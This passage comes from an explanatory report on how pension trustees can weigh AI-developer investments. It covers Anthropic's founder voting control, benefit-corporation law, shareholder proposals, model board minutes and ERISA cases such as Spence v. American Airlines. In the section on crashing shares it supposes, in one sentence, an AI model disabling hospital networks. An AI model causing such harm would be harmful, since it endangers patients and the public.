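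Refusing to buy at Anthropic's listing would have achieved almost nothing, because investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Someone else would have bought the example fund's allocation at the same $83. A refusal has more effect when buyers are scarce. After an accident, for instance, one pension fund's absence from a large junior bond issue could affect the interest rate.

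There is also an investment reason to wait, as some investors prefer to see a company's first earnings report before they buy. Waiting can mean missing a gain. $100 million of shares bought at the offer price had grown to about $146 million by 3 December. Waiting can also save money, since an investor who waited a week could have bought below $83. A fund that tracks an index gains little from refusing to buy unless it also changes its mandate, because its index managers will otherwise have to buy the shares.

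### What a vote is worth at Anthropic

Anthropic's Class A shares carry one vote each, but public shareholders can't win a contested vote with them. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share through Founder LLC, and that share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, including shareholder proposals. The proportion stays the same however many Class A shares the company issues. A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so on these matters four people can outvote all other shareholders combined.

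The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors through its own class of shares, which has no financial value. The Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three together, so the founders decide those as well. thezvi reports from the prospectus that Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, and that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

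The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

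The example fund's $2 billion would carry less than 0.1% of the votes. The fund could still signal its view by voting, if people read the result correctly. If the founders oppose a proposal and everyone votes, 30% support means that about 60% of the votes not held by the founders were in favour. Trustees and directors should look at the 60% figure.

The founders' control could last a long time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it starts to lapse only when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board would be slow. Because the trust would keep its majority, control still would not pass to ordinary shareholders.

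### What public benefit corporation law requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the company's stated benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Under the statute, they must also balance the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted these interests.

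The law does more to let directors spend money on safety than to let anyone force them to. A director who has no conflict of interest and makes an informed decision meets the balancing duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the choice. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and at a listed company they need to own, alone or together, 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The example fund has a thousand times that amount, so it could easily bring a case but would struggle to win one. Hospital patients injured by a model could not sue under this statute, though they might have other claims.

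The same flexibility works against investors who want more profit. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt its financial results and lower the value of its Class A shares, according to The Straits Times. A trustee who buys the shares accepts that possibility and should account for it in the price the fund is willing to pay.

### Does founder control make the company safer?

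Anthropic's founders argue that their control of the company protects its mission from market pressure. If its safety staff wanted to hold back a model for six months while a rival released one, shareholders who expected to sell within the year might vote for directors who would release Anthropic's model at once, but the founders could refuse. Anthropic says it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at hacking, and has chosen not to build image and video generators so that it can use the computing power for research and safety. The founders have also pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which gives them less personal reason to chase profit, though the charities will want the shares to do well.

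The argument depends on the founders being more careful than the shareholders they outvote. That may be true of Anthropic today. But the same votes would also let founders make a reckless decision over shareholders' objections, and a diversified fund has a stronger financial reason than a founder to pay for measures that prevent harm to other companies. The trust is a partial safeguard at best. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

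For years before Meta's settlement of up to $18 billion in August 2026, its managers resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. Nobody can show that conceding earlier would have avoided the payment, but the activists had identified a real financial risk and could not make Mark Zuckerberg address it.

When founders control a company, a trustee who invests in it relies heavily on their judgment. A board could reasonably trust that judgment based on the record so far and still not accept it as a substitute for outside testing.

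### How the other developers compare

Supervoting shares, which carry extra votes, are common in technology companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that they let founders keep control while owning a small share of the equity. Microsoft is the only large developer without them.

| Developer | Who can decide a contested shareholder vote | Separate body with power over safety |
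|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% | Trust that elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | No public shareholders yet | Foundation with a veto |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority | None |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | None |
| Microsoft | No single holder; one vote per share | None |

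OpenAI's foundation has more direct power than Anthropic's trust because it can veto decisions on safety and security, not only choose directors. State attorneys general also require it to focus on those subjects. The law professor Jesse Fried, quoted in Fortune (2026), doubts that the arrangement is permanent. He says that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to change their October 2025 agreement.

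If a diversified investor's fund manager offers less for OpenAI's shares because of the veto, the manager unintentionally gives the company a reason to remove it. A pension fund that wants developers to be careful should tell its managers whether it regards such safeguards as a drawback or a protection.

### Shareholder proposals and the new limits on them

A shareholder proposal is a request that an investor puts on the ballot at a company's annual meeting, usually for a report or a policy. The board can normally ignore it even if it passes. Proposals on AI have won substantial minorities of the vote. At Apple in February 2024, about 37% of votes backed a request for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. A similar proposal at Netflix that year won about 43%. Both concerned AI's effects on workers and the public rather than loss of control over a frontier model,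 so they are weak evidence of how investors would vote on safety testing.

Few proposals from Anthropic's new shareholders can reach a ballot soon. Under ownership thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, an investor must have held at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, to file a proposal. Someone who bought at the listing could not file until November 2027, probably in time for the 2028 meeting.

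American regulators have also made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 SEC staff withdrew guidance that had favoured proposals on issues of broad social importance. In November 2025 they stopped reviewing most requests to omit proposals for the season ending in September 2026, and said they would not object if a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for omitting one. A proposal about AI safety is therefore less likely to be excluded if it focuses on the company's own incidents and costs than if it focuses on risks to humanity.

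Another change affects the investors with the most votes. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company must report the holding, and passive holders can use a short form. SEC staff said in February 2025 that an investor may lose the right to use the short form if it presses a company's management too hard, for example by making its votes for directors depend on a change of policy. The example fund is far too small for this guidance to apply to it, but the guidance discourages the biggest index managers from using their influence on the fund's behalf.

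Many investors follow the recommendations of proxy advisers, firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis that research each ballot. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department to review how these firms operate. Glass Lewis had already said it would stop offering a single house recommendation from 2027. Trustees who relied on that advice will have to choose a voting policy, and could decide their position on AI proposals at the same time. Some large index managers, including BlackRock, also let pension clients choose a policy for shares in pooled funds, so a board with no direct holdings may still influence how those shares are voted.

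### Asking the company directly

Mark Levine, New York City's elected comptroller, tried persuasion before Anthropic listed. He oversees the city's pension investments, which serve more than 750,000 people. In a letter to Dario Amodei that became public on 15 October 2026, he asked Anthropic to suspend its listing until it had dealt with problems of safety, governance and the pace of development. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* quotes him as saying that the company should not be "proceeding headlong".

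Levine relied on Anthropic's own statements. According to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026), he cited Amodei's September call to slow development of the most advanced models and the prospectus's reported warning about risks to humanity. He argued that if those concerns were so serious, prudence should also apply to the timing of the listing. His point closest to a fiduciary argument, quoted in Daily Sabah, was that investors had to assess the same issues.

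Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. It published its prospectus 11 days later and listed on 19 November.

Levine had little leverage, because the city's funds held only about $7 million of Anthropic, through private equity, and their index funds would buy the shares whatever the company replied. The request was also only loosely connected to safety, since Anthropic already had ample cash and postponing the listing would not have forced it to slow its research. A company that stays private also doesn't have to keep publishing the accounts and risk warnings that investors need.

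Managing more money doesn't necessarily give investors more influence. In May 2026, New York City comptroller Mark Levine wrote to SpaceX jointly with the New York State comptroller and the chief executive of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund. Together they managed more than $1 trillion. They objected to a reported governance structure that they called the most favourable to managers ever brought to American public markets at that scale (NYC Comptroller, 2026). SpaceX listed the following month with power concentrated in Elon Musk.

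A narrower request would be easier to grant and to check. The example fund's board could ask the developer to publish how it would cope if a safety problem delayed its next model by 6, 12 or 24 months. If the only effect were to postpone all future profits by the same period, the company's value would fall by about 5.5%, 11% or 20% at a 12% discount rate. The fund's $2 billion stake would lose roughly $110 million, $210 million or $410 million. The developer could produce much better estimates because it knows its payment dates and loan terms. A company that has planned for a two-year delay can also more easily afford to stop when its safety staff advise it to.

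Asset managers who take up such requests face opposing pressure. In July 2025, 26 state financial officers wrote to asset managers that engagement with companies "should be minimal to begin with" (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter from 26 State Financial Officers to Asset Managers Regarding Fiduciary Duty*, 2025). The Labor Department's proposal of November 2026 would likewise require company plans to justify engagement by members' financial interests alone. A manager that serves both New York and Utah can't satisfy both clients with one policy, but it can defend to either of them asking a company what a halt would cost. Demanding that a company slow down for the public's sake would be much harder to defend.

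### Terms in private funds

A pension fund has its best chance to set conditions before it commits money to a private fund. If the example fund offered $200 million to a new $1 billion venture fund, it would supply a fifth of the money, whereas it owns only about 0.1% of a listed developer. The venture fund's manager might change the contract to get that investment.

Large investors often record special terms in a side letter, a separate agreement with the manager. For AI safety, the board could ask for:

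- notice within ten days of learning about a serious safety incident at a company the fund owns
- copies of any outside safety tests that the developer shares with the manager
- a limit on how much of the fund can go into one developer
- an excuse right, which lets the investor stay out of a particular deal.

A 10% limit would cap the fund's investment in any one developer at $100 million, and the board's share of that investment at $20 million. The limit protects members even if nobody can estimate the chance of an accident. An excuse right, which lets an investor opt out of a particular investment, needs more care, because a trustee who uses one for ethical reasons faces the same legal test as a trustee who sells listed shares.

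The manager can pass on only the information it receives. When many investors compete for a developer's shares, the developer may give a small buyer almost no right to information, and a popular manager may turn away a client who asks for too much. The board should therefore ask what rights the manager obtained in earlier deals.

These terms are also temporary. Reuters expects OpenAI to list in 2027, and after a listing a venture fund may give its investors the shares instead of selling them. The pension board would then hold shares in the developer directly, without the side letter, and would have to decide again whether to keep them.

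## Recording the decision and judging a claim of breach

Once the board has decided what to do with its $2 billion stake, it should write down why. By the time a member sues, the developer's shares may have halved or doubled, and the judge will know the outcome. A good record lets the judge see how the choice looked beforehand.

The record should state the question the board asked, who advised it, what evidence it weighed, why it decided as it did, who disagreed and when it will review the matter. Dissent is worth recording even though a claimant could quote it, because the majority's answer to an objection is good evidence that it considered the objection. Experts also disagree so widely about AI that minutes showing no dissent might suggest nobody had discussed the question.

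### A minute for the example fund

Suppose the board uses its earlier estimates and decides to halve the stake. A one-page minute might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the fund keep 2% of its assets in the developer, given the chance that a safety failure halts its sales or exposes it to large claims? |
| Advice | Written report from the investment consultant, who does no business with the developer. Legal advice on the fund's duties. |
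| Conflicts | One trustee owns shares in the developer. She left the room and did not vote. |
| Evidence | The developer's accounts and incident reports. Its answers to our seven questions, two of which it declined to answer. Estimates of the chance of a 12-month halt, from 3.3% to 30%. |
| Expected effect of halving the stake, over one year | A cost of $17 million on the low estimates. A gain of $30 million on the central estimates and $171 million on the high ones. |
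| Decision | Cut the stake to 1%, by seven votes to one. Keep voting the remaining shares. |
| Reasons | We expect safety failures to cost shareholders more than the price allows for. We are keeping half because our estimates are rough and the shares could rise sharply. We gave no weight to effects on people outside the fund. |
| Dissent | One trustee would keep 2%, because other investors have read the same incident reports and the price probably reflects them. The majority accepts that this is possible, which is another reason to keep half. |
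| Review | At the March meeting, or within two weeks of a serious incident, a ban on sales or a loss of insurance. |

The board should attach the consultant's report so that a reader can check the arithmetic. It could write an equally good minute for keeping the full 2%, as long as it explained why it trusted the market price and what would change its mind.

### Three defective minutes

If the minutes list the fund's returns and fees but never mention the developer, the board might still win in court. An American fiduciary who investigated badly is not liable if a proper investigation would have led to the same choice. But the trustees would have to reconstruct their reasons from memory years later, while a claimant's lawyer questioned them.

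A board that uses boilerplate might write, "The committee considered all relevant risks, including those relating to artificial intelligence, and was satisfied." That sentence could appear in the minutes of any meeting about any company, so it doesn't show whether the trustees discussed the developer for an hour or not at all.

A board is most exposed when its minutes present a moral aim as a financial one, as in this record of a decision to sell out of an AI developer: "The committee resolved to sell all its shares because uncontrolled AI development poses an unacceptable long-term financial risk." The record doesn't estimate the loss or compare it with the return the fund is giving up. It also doesn't explain why the fund still owns the developer's chip suppliers, which an AI accident could also hurt. If the chair had emailed a colleague that "we shouldn't be bankrolling this", a court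 might conclude that the board had hidden its real reason. To fix the problem, the board would have to reconsider the decision on financial grounds, not just reword the minutes, and it might reach a different answer.

### *Spence v. American Airlines*

Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines and its benefits committee in 2023 on behalf of members of two 401(k) plans worth about $26 billion. At trial he argued that BlackRock, which ran the plans' index funds, used the funds' shares to vote for climate and social goals. By then he had dropped his challenge to the ESG funds on the plans' menu. His main example was BlackRock's 2021 vote against Exxon's management.

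The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) describes a committee that met at least quarterly, kept minutes, hired the consultancy Aon to assess managers, and had in-house analysts check Aon's work. Judge Reed O'Connor found no breach of prudence, because American's process matched or exceeded what other plans did. Spence could not name another fiduciary of a comparable plan who had dropped BlackRock or taken back its votes after the Exxon vote. The judge called his finding "a shocking result" because he thought the largest firms had rigged the standard that protected them.

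The judge did find a breach of loyalty. BlackRock owned more than 5% of American's shares and about $400 million of its debt. The executive who supervised BlackRock for the plans also managed the airline's own financial relationship with it, and he described both roles in the same email exchange. Another executive, who chaired the committee, wrote approvingly of BlackRock's stance on climate change without mentioning any benefit to members. BlackRock's contract required it to certify every quarter that its votes had followed its guidelines, but it repeatedly failed to do so. The supervising executive testified that he had received the certificates, then had to correct himself. The committee did not properly discuss proxy voting until September 2023, after Spence had sued.

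O'Connor accepted that a fiduciary may consider a social or environmental factor as a means to a financial end, but required a sound basis for calling it financial. He gave the example of a manager who marks down 7-Eleven because its large sugary drinks could cause diabetes. A board that sold AI shares because "AI could hurt people" would have the same problem unless it could show how that harm would hurt shareholders financially. O'Connor was less clear about mixed motives. He described investing with both financial and other aims as non-financial, but also said a claimant must show that other interests "primarily motivated" the fiduciary. A trustee can't safely rely on the second, more lenient statement. In Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*, one commentator calls the line between ESG as an end and ESG as a guide to performance "fuzzy".

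O'Connor also thought it made no economic sense for a shareholder to push a company to undermine its own profits. That reasoning is a problem for a diversified fund that wants a developer to accept lower profits to protect the fund's other holdings. A board that gives this protection as its reason should record how much it estimates those holdings would gain.

The lawsuit put the plans' losses at more than $15 million, an estimate American called "deeply flawed", according to Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Held Liable for 401(k) Plan ESG Investing*. Exxon's share price had rebounded quickly after the vote. In its *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on 30 September, the court awarded no damages because Spence had not proved an actual loss or linked one to the breach. It did issue an injunction, which:

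- bars voting and other shareholder activity for non-financial ends
- adds two independent members to the committee for five years
- requires a yearly report on American's financial ties to the plans' managers and advisers, and yearly certificates that managers invest and vote only for financial reasons
- requires American to publish its own and its managers' memberships of ESG groups
- separates the staff who oversee a manager for the plans from those who handle American's own dealings with it, if the manager owns at least 3% of American's shares or any of its fixed debt.

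The certificates must state that managers pursue only objectives based on "provable financial performance". That standard would be hard to apply to AI safety, since nobody can prove the probability of an accident that hasn't happened. But the order binds only American Airlines.

In February 2026 the judge refused to reconsider but allowed American to comply by collecting certificates from its managers and having an outside consultant review them. He also awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million they requested. Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), written two weeks later, said that American might still appeal. Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* shows no appeal, although such records can be incomplete. Danielle Fugere of As You Sow told Bloomberg Government that the ruling would be unlikely to survive an appeal, because the judge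 second-guessed investment decisions without finding any harm to members.

The case is a warning to trustees who want to use members' money for a cause. But American was liable largely because it failed to question a manager with which it had business ties, so *Spence* could also help a claimant who says that trustees did too little. For example, a chipmaker's treasurer might sit on its 401(k) committee. If the committee kept a fund with a large stake in an AI developer that buys the company's chips, and never discussed the developer's break-ins, a member could argue that the committee was protecting a customer.

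### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant needs standing, which in an American federal court means a personal injury that the court can remedy. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retired employees alleged that mismanagement had cost the bank's pension plan about $750 million. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing, because the plan had made every payment of their fixed monthly pensions and would pay the same amount whether they won or lost. Members of the example fund would have the same difficulty if it were a company plan with fixed pensions. Even if the developer's shares became worthless, the fund would still have $98 billion to pay their pensions. The Labor Department could sue instead.

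Members of a 401(k) plan bear investment losses themselves, so standing is easier for them to show, but it isn't automatic. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit* reports that the appeals court covering Texas ruled that savers lacked standing in an earlier suit over a low-yield option in American's 401(k) plan. The same court has since set aside a judgment for BP's retirees because the trial judge had not examined standing rigorously enough, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Undoes BP Retirees' Pension Info Suit Win*. If American did appeal, Spence's failure to prove a loss could put his standing in question.

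The claimant must also prove a breach, which can occur long after the fund bought the investment. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), employees complained that their plan offered retail versions of funds when cheaper versions were available. The plan had chosen some of them more than six years before the suit, outside ERISA's time limit. The Supreme Court held unanimously that fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, so members can sue over a failure to do so within that limit. It did not say how often fiduciaries should review investments. A committee that approved a stake in an AI developer in 2025 therefore couldn't rely on that approval alone after the break-ins of July 2026.

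Claimants often cannot see a committee's discussions when they sue, so they point to poor returns instead. *Anderson v. Intel* addresses what those returns must be compared with. After the 2008 financial crisis, Intel added hedge funds and private equity to its retirement funds to reduce risk. Winston Anderson, a former employee, sued in 2019 because the funds had lagged more conventional ones. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2025. It required a "meaningful benchmark" for the comparison. Goodwin's *ERISA Litigation Update Newsletters* (2025) explains that Anderson's comparison funds did not qualify because they held more in shares. A concurring opinion added that a claimant who directly alleges a flawed process needs no comparison, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Poised To Address ERISA Pleading Standards For Underperformance Claims* (2026).

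The Supreme Court heard the case on 6 October 2026 and seemed inclined to require a "meaningful benchmark", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Signals Support for 'Meaningful Benchmark' Requirement*. Justice Kagan said that the two investments need not be "precisely the same". The federal government proposed asking only whether the investments share the same goals. The case was still undecided when Legal 500's *What The Intel 401(k) Lawsuit Means For Workers In Large Plans* appeared on 17 November 2026. The ruling could also affect how committees choose funds, because the Labor Department's proposed safe harbour also uses the phrase "meaningful benchmark", as The Daily Upside's *Supreme Court May Decide the Future of 401(k) Investment Benchmarks* points out.

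The benchmark rule matters because a claimant whose case survives dismissal usually gets access to the committee's documents. In American's case, the emails were far more damaging than the investment returns.

To recover money, the claimant must then prove a loss and connect it to the breach. In the Fifth Circuit, if a claimant shows a breach and an apparent loss, the burden can shift to the fiduciary to prove that something else caused the loss, though it did not shift in Spence.

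### Suits over climate risk

The best-known complaints that trustees ignored a long-term risk are about climate change. Mark McVeigh, a young member of the Australian fund REST, sued it in 2018, alleging that it disclosed and managed climate risk poorly. In the 2020 settlement, REST accepted that climate change was a material financial risk and adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050. McVeigh got much of what he wanted, but because the case settled, it set no precedent for later claimants.

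In *McGaughey v USS*, two members of Britain's main university pension scheme sued the directors of the company that acts as its trustee. They sued on the company's behalf and complained, among other things, that the scheme still held fossil-fuel investments without an adequate plan to sell them. In 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to let the case continue, largely because the members couldn't show that the company itself had suffered a loss. A member with a similar complaint about AI would probably do better to sue the trustee directly for breach of trust.

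Four young Canadians sued CPP Investments in Ontario in October 2025, alleging that its handling of climate risk exposes their future pensions to undue loss. Much of the harm they fear is decades away, which makes loss hard to prove. A pension fund member who sued over AI risk before any accident could face the same problem, but a sudden crash would cause a loss that a court could measure.

Members of New York City's pension funds complained, conversely, that the funds had done too much by selling nearly $4 billion of fossil-fuel shares. A state judge dismissed their case in 2024 because the sale did not affect their fixed pensions, much as in *Thole*. Law360's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al* described the fund as having "escaped" the suit by March 2025. The standing requirement can therefore protect a public fund that sells for ethical reasons as well as one that ignores a risk,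 but it doesn't make either decision lawful.

### If the shares crash, or double

To get past the problem of standing, suppose the example fund were a $100 billion 401(k) plan in which one member has $200,000.

In the first case, the committee kept 2% in the developer and never discussed safety. A model then disabled hospital networks and the shares fell by 80%. The plan lost $1.6 billion and the member lost $3,200. Because the minutes don't mention safety, she can allege a flawed process without finding a comparable fund. The committee would reply that the market price already reflected the public warnings and that hardly any other plan asked about AI safety. Under the reasoning on prudence in *Spence*, the second point could be enough to defeat her claim.

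Causation would be even harder for her to prove than breach. A court would have to decide what the committee would have done after a proper inquiry. The example board's estimates fell on both sides of the break-even point, so a prudent committee might have kept all the shares, in which case the failure to ask cost her nothing. If it would instead have sold half the stake and earned 8% on the money elsewhere, the plan would have been $880 million better off and she $1,760 better off. Her case would be stronger if the developer had admitted something alarming to investors who did ask.

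In the second case, the committee excluded the developer, whose shares then doubled while everything else returned 8%. The plan missed a gain of $1.84 billion, and the member missed $3,680. The member can show loss and causation fairly simply by comparing the plan with the same portfolio including the developer, which should satisfy even a strict benchmark rule.

Her difficulty is proving a breach. Minutes that recorded genuine financial reasons would probably defeat her claim. But if emails showed that the committee wanted to slow AI down, she would have a breach of loyalty and, unlike Spence, a large measurable loss. ERISA can make fiduciaries personally liable for losses that their breaches cause. A committee that excludes a developer therefore needs a better record than one that keeps the index weight.

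Neither member is likely to sue alone over a few thousand dollars, so their lawyers would want to represent the whole plan. That has become harder in some courts. Mondaq's *2026 ERISA Litigation Developments* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit broke up a class of more than 4,000 savers at the insurer Genworth because their experiences with the disputed funds varied too much. Results could vary as much between members who bought into a fund before a sharp rise in an AI developer's shares and those who bought in after it. But the fees in *Spence* show that lawyers can be paid millions of dollars even if members recover nothing.
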